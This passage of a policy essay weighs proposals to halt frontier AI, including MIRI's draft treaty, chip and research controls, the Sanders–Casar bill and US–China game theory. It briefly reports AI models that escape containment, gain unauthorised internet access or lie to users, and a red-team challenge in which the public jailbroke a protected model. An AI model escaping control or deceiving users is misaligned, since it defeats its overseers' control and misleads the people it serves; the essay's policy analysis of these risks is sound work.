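The 16-chip threshold makes sense on these figures, because breaking the main limit using undeclared chips would take two years. But under the timetable, governments would not find the smallest clusters until the second year, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline.

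Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore pass the main limit in twelve days. The limit is meant to be well below the point of danger, though, and the same cluster would need more than three years for a training run a hundred times larger, during which somebody might notice it. However, the paper estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a country building a larger secret cluster might not have to buy the chips openly.

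New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so connecting them with slow cables would let a company serve its customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the results match. Chips that could securely report or limit their own use would make most visits unnecessary, but they probably need another two to five years of development. Until then,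 the chips would have to stay off unless inspectors were on site.

### What inspectors would struggle to check

Better training methods would make any limit on computing power less effective each year, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and ways to design and manufacture better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

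Research is much harder to monitor than data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and developing a new method may take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A government would probably notice a secret project with hundreds of staff but could easily miss one with three.

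The usual precedent is the control of nuclear weapons. Under an American law of 1946, information about making them is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person works outside government. In 1994, several governments set up a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills. Paying AI researchers to do something else might also be cheaper than policing them. But a nuclear physicist with a secret design still needs uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and those are much harder to get than the few computers an AI researcher might need.

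Models that have already been published cannot be recalled, because anyone may have a copy. The draft is therefore meant only to stop people from substantially improving them. Even that would be difficult, because by the paper's figures, anyone could keep 16 chips without declaring them and use them to reach the limit on further training in about 73 days.

The largest gap in MIRI's draft has opened since it was written. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not yet speed up the creation of superintelligence very much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. If governments stopped all large training runs now, they would also have to stop anyone from using existing models to find better methods. The paper warns that monitoring for such use is much harder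 than monitoring training, and may become impossible as models improve.

### What if a country cheats or leaves?

Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use satellites and other intelligence, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was happening at the site.

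Members would usually respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them in a military strike. They would have to explain the reason publicly and stop once the danger had passed. This last resort is a legal version of Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal to bomb rogue data centres if necessary. Scher and colleagues compare it to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

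A country could leave after giving twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters first. Other members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. The draft's commentary acknowledges that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all of this at once. In one possible sequence, the American and Chinese leaders begin by issuing a joint declaration and exchanging some information, then warn each other before large training runs, and later test inspection methods. The limits take effect only at the fourth of six stages. The last two stages are solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it.

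### Would a cheaper plan work?

It is tempting to drop the most expensive or intrusive parts. MIRI's case against doing so is that each omission leaves a different way to build superintelligence:

- If only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.
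- If governments limited training but not research, more efficient methods would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous.
- If they tracked only new chips, a country could use old ones. New chips may soon greatly outnumber these, but what matters is how many chips nobody is watching, not what share of the total they are.
- If registration were voluntary, some owners would refuse, and each government would assume that the other was hiding something.

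The argument is strong if a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, but weaker if the main danger is that citizens lose their leverage. To replace most of a country's workers and officials, a government would have to run AI on an enormous number of chips, in data centres that satellites can see; ten hidden clusters of 1,000 chips would not be enough. Someone who wanted a halt to protect democratic control, and was not worried about a secret superintelligence, could therefore accept a narrower plan that left small clusters and most research alone.

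Scher and colleagues also consider whether their plan is too lenient. If governments destroyed the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, but a country that broke the agreement could then resume AI development much sooner.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill before the US Congress that comes closest to a halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and stop the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced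 system and get its approval before deploying one. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violating the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The new department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The American pause would not wait for those agreements, and Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere had objected to this.

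The pause would end once the government finished its work, whether or not anyone had learned to make advanced AI safe. An administration that wanted AI to advance quickly could issue weak rules within months, while one that disliked the department could leave it unstaffed and accidentally prolong the pause for years. Sanders used a similar condition in March in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Both conditions are easy to check, but neither depends on how dangerous the next model is.

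### Can a law define superintelligence?

Anyone who could go to prison for building superintelligence needs to know in advance what counts as superintelligence, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague. The sponsors' definition changed within three weeks. On 3 September, a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Roll Call, the version they unveiled on 23 September covered only AI that exceeded human cognition.

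The difference matters for democratic control because AI that only matched people could still replace most of them at work. The earlier wording would have banned such AI, but it might also have covered models already on sale, depending on which tasks a court chose and whether it compared the model with an average person or the best expert. Sanders used a higher standard in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), where he described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human" that can operate beyond human control.

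The bill's second test is whether an AI could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can safely check this by experiment, so prosecutors would have to rely on expert predictions, and a company could find experts who disagreed.

To catch dangerous systems earlier, the bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. Testers can look for these abilities now, but current models sometimes lie to their users, so under a strict reading the bill might ban products that hundreds of millions of people use. Under a looser reading, companies would be left to argue about how much deception the bill allows.

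The definition of superintelligence in MIRI's draft also refers to the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would seldom need to use it. Under the draft, any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Drink-driving laws work similarly, in that police have to prove only that a driver's blood alcohol was over the limit, not that the driver was impaired. Such a rule punishes some people who were safe and misses some who were dangerous, but everyone can know what the limit is.

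Lawmakers could therefore state that the purpose of a ban is to prevent superintelligence, and enforce it by limiting computing power and requiring permission before training. The Sanders–Casar bill already includes part of this approach, since it would require companies to submit plans. The department it would create could set the limits, which would make the ban more enforceable than another attempt to define superintelligence, which nobody has built.

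### Stopping without a new law

OpenAI has shown on a small scale that a company can stop quickly. On 20 September 2026, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In August, it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by attempting tasks.

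OpenAI described its new safeguards in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop any job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before its own staff can use it and again before release.

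These are real improvements, and OpenAI might not have made them as quickly if training had continued. But when OpenAI resumed training, it had better containment and still no solution to the problem of models that try to escape. It also decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart. The halt MIRI wants would start with the same order to switch off the jobs, but it would have to last for years while the company's investors and rivals waited.

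Some campaigners hope a court will order a halt. On 12 November, Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to the insurance news site Claims Journal. They want to block further development of the most advanced AI. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

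A court can order a company to stop an unlawful practice, so the plaintiffs would not need a new law or a majority in Congress. They would still have to persuade a judge that developing frontier AI is an unfair business practice, and California's main law on such practices usually requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. An order would bind only the companies in the case and would not affect developers in China. The judge would also have to decide which models counted as the most advanced and, if the companies later asked to resume, whether they had become safe enough. A regulator would face the same questions, but a judge would have no inspectors or technical staff to help answer them.

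### What would end a halt?

Countries have little experience of ending agreements once they have succeeded. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight cases, including treaties on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most of their provisions on ending cover countries that want to leave early.

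Finke graded several possible exit conditions for an AI agreement on four criteria. The table covers whether a condition reflects the real level of danger and whether everyone could agree that it had been met. It omits how much freedom the condition leaves each country and whether the condition has worked before.

| Exit condition | Reflects the danger | Easy to verify | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
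| None | Medium | High | The halt may continue after the danger has passed |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race on the day it ends |
| A country leaves because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | Other countries may reject its reasons |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could cause an incident to prolong the halt, and safe old models don't prove that new ones are safe |
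| A single global AI project | Medium | High | The project would still have to decide when to go ahead |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody has agreed how much is enough |

Finke places Aguirre's position in the first row, because Aguirre thinks humanity should never build some kinds of AI. MIRI's suggestions combine several other rows. Scher and colleagues want proven alignment methods, strong controls against misuse and a global project under international monitoring.

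Progress in safety is in principle the best condition for ending a halt, but tests of it can mislead a government into lifting the halt too early. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

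Since nobody yet knows the right condition, Finke recommends that countries first agree to a five-year limit on AI and set up an organisation to propose conditions during that time. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the countries could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

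Finke's proposal would be a pause that might turn into a conditional halt. If the negotiations failed, development would resume after seven years at most, even if AI was no safer. MIRI's draft, by contrast, has no end date, and the United States and China would both have to agree before anyone could raise the limits, so a disagreement would keep the halt in place. The time limit makes Finke's proposal less risky for a government to sign, and therefore easier to accept, but it also gives less protection if making AI safe turns out to be hard.

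Neither plan gives citizens a direct say in when development resumes. Under MIRI's draft, two governments could raise the limits without anyone else's consent, and one of them does not hold free elections. The Statement on Superintelligence requires strong public support as well as scientific agreement, and a country could adopt the requirement for public support on its own. For example, Congress could forbid the American member of the council to vote for a higher limit without congressional approval. That would give American voters a veto through Congress, but most of the world would still have none.

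### When a halt becomes a long slowdown

As Finke points out, a limit on computing power does not stop progress by itself, because better data and methods would keep improving models that stay below the limit. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but they would probably not work perfectly. If secret work and accidental discoveries still improved efficiency by 30% a year, the gain over twenty years would be 190-fold. Researchers now achieve that in a little under five years, so AI would still be advancing at about a quarter of its current speed.

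The technical body could try to offset the gain by lowering the limit. But after twenty years the limit would have to be about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which 16 of today's H100s could reach in four days. Inspectors would then have to search for clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard, or accept that capabilities would keep rising. Eventually, this kind of halt needs either a solution to the alignment problem or much more intrusive policing.

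Even a halt that held perfectly would probably end gradually. Finke expects governments to raise the limit in steps, each with its own condition, and the AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China do something similar. After the first increase, developers would again build more capable models in stages that depended on tests and safeguards, as Amodei wants them to do now. They would have years more safety research to draw on, and would need permission before each step.

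## Would rivals race on, and could a halt itself harm democracy?

A halt led by the American and Chinese governments would fail if either decided to race instead. Many critics expect China to race, which would leave an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI in the world. Amodei gives this danger as one of his reasons for not stopping. Others think a halt could itself harm democracy, because a government strong enough to enforce it might be hard to restrain. Critics also object that a halt would deprive people of cures and wealth, and that no democracy would adopt one or keep it going for long.

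### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

People who expect China to race on often picture a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In Grace's example, two countries can each spend 1 unit on weapons, and if only one does, it takes the other's wealth, worth 10. The table applies her numbers to the United States and China, with the American result first in each cell.

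| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **United States builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If China holds back, the United States gains 9 by building and nothing by holding back. If China builds, the United States loses 1 by building too and 10 by holding back. Building is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both build and each ends up 1 worse off than if both had held back.

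Landemore and Tang, who proposed the global citizens' assembly, think the AI race is more like a stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. The stag would feed everyone for days, so nobody prefers the hare, and a hunter leaves only when he stops trusting the others to stay. For AI, the stag is enough time to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead over rivals. They think the lead is worth less because it might end in ruin for everyone, including the leader.

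Grace shows how danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each country loses 10, and that otherwise the rules are as before. A country that builds alone gives up 1 and then has an even chance of losing or gaining 10, so it loses 1 on average.

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
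| **United States builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now each country should do whatever the other does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to switch, and the same is true if both build. Which outcome they reach depends on how much they trust each other. With these numbers, the United States should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that China will too. (At exactly 80%, both choices lose an average of 2.) Inspections can raise that confidence.

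Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of disaster is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is positive until *p* reaches 45%. Below that, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 90%, a country should hold back even if its rival builds. Grace invented these payoffs, however, and points out that extinction would be far worse than they imply. If a disaster were worth −100 instead of −10, the race would become a stag hunt once *p* passed about 8%. Two people who put the risk of extinction at 10% and 2% could therefore disagree about whether racing makes sense even if they agreed about everything else.

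The argument for seeing the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is that a government acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be very low. Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi Jinping has said the technology must develop under human control. A government that sees little danger will build AI no matter what its rival does. The rival, knowing this, may build too, even if it thinks the danger is serious.

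The stag hunt also fits the danger of extinction better than the danger of citizens losing power. Extinction would kill leaders too, so both governments have a reason to avoid it. But a ruler whose AI replaced workers, soldiers and officials would lose nothing when citizens lost their leverage, and might welcome it. Two governments could therefore cooperate to prevent extinction while both building AI systems that make their citizens powerless.

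*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that companies are racing because none wants to be the one that holds back. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, denies that the race is a coordination problem of this kind. He replies that extinction would kill the engineers and investors too, and that everyone would share benefits such as medicines and higher incomes. In his view, each company therefore already has a reason to weigh the dangers properly, and companies race because they disagree about the facts. If he is right, good evidence would slow them down more than a treaty would. Beliefs clearly matter a great deal, but the gains are less widely shared than he suggests, because the winner of a race gets money and power that nobody else does.

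### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for all of it, so the name does not show that the two governments are starting to negotiate over superintelligence. China's State Council, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments describe its purpose in nearly the same words, as exchanging views on risks and benefits. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy,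 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

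None of this restrains either country's AI development. The incident channel would only let one government warn the other that a model had escaped. Such channels can still be a useful beginning. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline removed no warheads, but less than two months later the same governments signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

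Grace wrote in 2022 that if fear of China was the only thing stopping the United States from slowing down, China was in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. Xi has now proposed cooperation, though not a slowdown, while the American president rejects global rules. Xi's proposal may be self-interested, because China has much less computing power than the United States and would gain from any limit that applied equally to both. But nobody can know whether China would refuse a halt until an American government offers one.

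### Does the same objection apply to slowing down?

In a comment on Sharpe's essay, Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that if the United States slowed down alone, China would catch up. The two countries would then be nearly level at the most dangerous stage, and neither would have time to spare for safety. He supports international agreements to restrain AI companies, but compares an American pause without such an agreement to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons and hoping that Russia and China would do the same.

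Larks, another commenter, thinks a pause by the leading country could turn out differently. Its rival might get so far ahead that it could be careful without losing its lead, or it might feel less pressure and pause too. The rival might also slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in its chips. Shulman thought the first two outcomes less likely. He saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to narrow.

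This problem applies to a long slowdown as much as to a halt. If American action alone can delay AI by at most about a year, as the AI Futures Project expects, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days fits easily within that limit, but Amodei's "extra year or two" might not. The AI Futures Project's own ten-year plan needs a deal with China, as MIRI's halt does. People who favour a decade of slower progress therefore can't use the China objection against a halt without weakening their own case.

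A country might sometimes be right to slow down alone, even if its rival never does, because losing a race can be better than winning it with an unsafe system. Grace built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Putting everything into safety would cut the country's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but it should still do so, because half the benefit of its safety research also goes to the rival, who is then less likely to cause a disaster. Grace says the model is probably not very good, and the result depends on the rival using the research.

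A narrower deal might be easier to reach than either MIRI's treaty or a ten-year plan. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data-centre capacity anyone may build. Other countries could join and be allowed to build more to serve their own people. Such a limit would be fairly easy to check from space, and voters already dislike data centres. But all existing chips would keep running and research would continue, so the limit is a way to slow AI down rather than stop it.

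### Could enforcing a halt concentrate power?

MIRI's draft agreement would give governments a lot of power over a small number of people. Owners of home computers would barely notice it, but officials could monitor AI researchers and forbid them to publish some of what they know.

Controls of this kind have led to censorship before. In 1979 the US government used its law on nuclear secrets to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article, based on public sources, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The order lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. A ban on certain AI methods could affect many more people, because those methods overlap with ordinary statistics and computer science.

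Scientists can do some of this work themselves. Grace describes how physicists, led by Leo Szilárd, kept nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. They sometimes sent papers to journals to establish who made a discovery first, and asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. An arrangement like this can work without police, but only if nearly everyone agrees to it.

Secrecy also makes decisions hard to contest. If inspectors closed a laboratory because it had found a dangerous way to train AI, they could not publish the evidence without spreading the method. Voters would have to trust the inspectors, or rely on a court that could hear the case in private. Emergency powers raise a similar problem because they tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 45 years later.

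A law could make the powers to enforce the halt expire unless legislators renewed them, which would protect citizens but weaken the halt. If Congress had to vote every two years, each vote would give AI companies a chance to end the halt, and after a few uneventful years they might well succeed. A better compromise might be to keep the limits on training indefinitely but make the power to question researchers or search buildings expire.

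A halt now would also preserve the lead of the companies with the best models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by protecting them from any new competitor with a better product. Countries with no frontier AI might object even more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967, and India has always refused to sign, partly because it thinks this is unfair. An AI treaty would need to offer countries like India something in return, such as guaranteed access to existing models.

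A halt poses real dangers to democracy, but continued development might concentrate power more. A halt would rely on human inspectors, judges and police, and voters could elect a party that promised to repeal it. If the leverage argument is right, a government with AI that could do those people's jobs would be much harder to resist. Continued development would also bring surveillance. If anyone could use a model that helps design biological weapons, governments would want to monitor all its users.

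The comparison is less favourable to a halt in two respects. Existing models can help a government read and sort millions of private messages, and a halt that limited only training would not prevent this. The alternative to a halt may also be pacing rather than a race to superintelligence. Pacing through waiting periods and embedded evaluators would give governments far less power over citizens than MIRI's controls on research would. Someone who thought pacing would keep a small group from controlling superintelligence could reasonably see a halt as the greater threat to democracy.

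### What would people give up?

If Amodei is right that AI will soon cure most major diseases, even a short halt would mean many more deaths. Caution has done harm before. Grace notes that from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether researchers would have found a vaccine that worked, but one that prevented a tenth of those deaths would have saved 1.25 million lives over 25 years.

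A halt would not end medical progress with AI. Scientists would keep today's general-purpose models, and most proposals would let them build new narrow ones. AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of around 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Grace thinks narrow AI could do a lot for medicine and longevity, especially if money and talent moved to it from general-purpose AI, though she says others disagree. Sharpe also expects AI tools to help cure diseases and advance science.

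The line between narrow and general AI would cause some trouble in practice. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, which is just above the limit in MIRI's draft, so a larger successor would need an exemption. Regulators could grant one fairly safely, because a model trained on proteins can't run a company or write software. It might help someone design a dangerous virus, but that is a reason to regulate biology models with or without a halt.

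Better AI also speeds up only part of medicine. A new drug usually takes ten years or more to develop, and much of that time is spent on human trials. AI may choose better drugs to test, but doctors still have to wait to see whether a patient's cancer comes back. A halt would slow progress less in fields where trials, factories or regulators cause most of the delay.

Continuations argues that companies will need years to make full use of current AI models, so racing to build better ones brings diminishing returns. A shared slowdown would let income catch up with spending. The post gives no figures for this. It accepts that share prices would probably fall, but argues that a managed fall now would do less damage than a larger one later.

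People would mainly lose the very rapid science that Amodei expects from AI that can do a researcher's entire job, from choosing a disease to study to interpreting the results. No collection of narrow tools is likely to match that. But an AI that could do this could also replace the researcher, and probably most other office workers. Much of AI's greatest benefit therefore depends on the same abilities that worry people who care about democratic control.

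### Have people given up valuable technologies before?

Grace disputes the common view that a technology as valuable as AI is bound to arrive, whatever governments do. She argues that people pursue very few of the technologies they could, and have often slowed down valuable ones because of worries about safety or ethics. The table shows some of her examples, with reasons why AI may be different.

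| Technology | What restrained it | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning and gene-edited babies | Bans and moral disapproval in many countries, without a treaty; China jailed a scientist who edited embryos | Few companies expected to profit |
| Nuclear power | Public opposition and strict safety rules | Other fuels could replace it, and France built dozens of reactors anyway |
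| Genetically modified food | Regulation and distrust, especially in Europe | American farmers planted it widely |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty bans them | The Soviet Union signed and then ran a huge secret programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties limit their testing and spread | Bombs need rare materials, and nine countries have them |

The examples show that some useful technologies can be stopped. Cloning is particularly encouraging, because countries with very different cultures reached similar rules without negotiating. But none of these technologies had attracted trillions of dollars of investment when people restrained it. In most cases, some country carried on. That did little harm elsewhere when the product was maize, but one country carrying on with superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a halt.

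Grace also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. But that delay happened because people overlooked an opportunity, and nobody is overlooking AI.

Her better argument is that a superintelligence likely to kill its makers has no economic value. Nobody needs a treaty against eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to do it. If company heads and presidents believed that superintelligence would probably kill them, they would need little persuading to stop. The political problem would then mostly be convincing them of the danger, as Barnett suggests. This reasoning doesn't support the leverage argument, because replacement AI could be very profitable for its owners.

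### Is it easier to stop AI than to regulate it?

Some campaigners think that "stop" has a better chance politically than detailed rules. Voters can understand it without knowing what a safety case is. Legislators don't have to predict which abilities will prove dangerous. Officials can check whether a data centre is training a large model more easily than they can judge whether the model is safe. A simple prohibition also leaves less to the discretion of companies and politicians, and most Americans trust neither group on AI.

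Grace similarly argues that regulators don't need to understand AI very well to slow it down. Rules made in ignorance slow things down all the time, usually by accident, and obstructing a car takes much less knowledge than making it run well.

This is true, but it supports slowing AI more than halting it. Clumsy rules that delay most projects and let a few through can still slow the average pace. A halt has to stop nearly all the dangerous projects, so its rules need to be much more precise. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill have already struggled to define superintelligence, and a limit on computing power would need regular adjustment. Clumsy rules could also obstruct the safety research that a halt is supposed to make time for.

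A simple demand may still be politically useful if it starts a movement that would never form around reporting requirements. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but few seem to vote on it. They would have to care much more about the issue, as they might if they lost their jobs.

### Could workers win a ban?

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, propose that labour movements could win a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research. They are responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who suggested that people who want a ban should let AI accidents happen and use them to win support. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is right to let people be harmed for this purpose. Companies could also dismiss a small accident as a fault they had fixed, and a large one might come too late.

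Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss. Sterri and Skjelbred expect rapid automation to turn unions in many countries against AI, along with small businesses and employers' groups that also stand to lose. Unions have far more members than AI safety organisations do, and may find it easier to coordinate across borders. They would want to freeze AI before it took more jobs, and a freeze would also protect everyone from extinction.

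The proposal depends on automation being fast. If jobs disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and those who lose out may blame themselves for not retraining. By this argument, successful pacing would make a ban less likely. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that it might even make sense, in the short run, to speed up automation and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and a basic income, because those measures would lessen the harm to workers.

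They admit that this is ethically dubious. Unemployment might also bring authoritarian parties to power, make war more likely, or leave more skilled people angry enough to misuse AI. The plan might have to stay secret, since workers are unlikely to follow people who helped take their jobs. Anyone who wants a halt in order to protect democracy should reject this part of the plan, because it would deliberately harm citizens and hide the reason from them.

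Timing is also a problem, because workers would be angriest after losing their jobs, when they could no longer threaten to strike. The Luddites were angry enough to break textile machines in England from 1811, but Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime and sent thousands of soldiers against them. By contrast, Hollywood's writers still had jobs in 2023, when they struck for 148 days and won limits on studios' use of AI.

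Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that AI will become dangerous before it replaces many workers. They answer that investors need to see profits, so companies will have to sell products that automate ordinary work along the way. But the AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research before it can do most other office work. A company could then have extremely capable systems while most people still had their jobs.

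Unions could campaign for a halt without any of this. They would have to persuade members who are still employed that their jobs are at risk, which is hard but involves no deception. They would also have to ask for more than the writers did. The writers' contract limited how their employers use AI, but a contract like that can't stop another company from training a better model.

### What if a halt broke down?

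Countries could also agree to a halt and later abandon it. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, which prevented an expensive race for more than a decade. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A new race followed, and by the end of 1937 Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever made.

With AI, the danger is a sudden jump in capability. If training methods still improved by 30% a year under the restrictions on research, a chip would be about 14 times as effective for training after ten years. That equals almost two and a half years of improvement at today's rate, and companies could use all of it in their first large training run after the restrictions collapsed. Any chips made in the meantime would add to the jump. AI would still be much less capable than after ten years of uninterrupted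 development, but safety testers would have less warning than if it had improved gradually.

The jump would probably be worse after a ban on using AI that still let companies develop it, which is a good reason to stop development itself. Sterri and Skjelbred think investors would keep funding research while lobbying against such a ban, and the temptation to release the unused systems would grow as they improved. When the ban ended, very capable models would arrive all at once in a society that had never tested them on a smaller scale, and unemployment would rise much faster than if automation had been gradual.

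Raising the limits in small steps would soften the jump if governments ended a halt together. But a country that left the halt to race would have no reason to follow that schedule, and its rivals might start racing before they knew how fast it was going.
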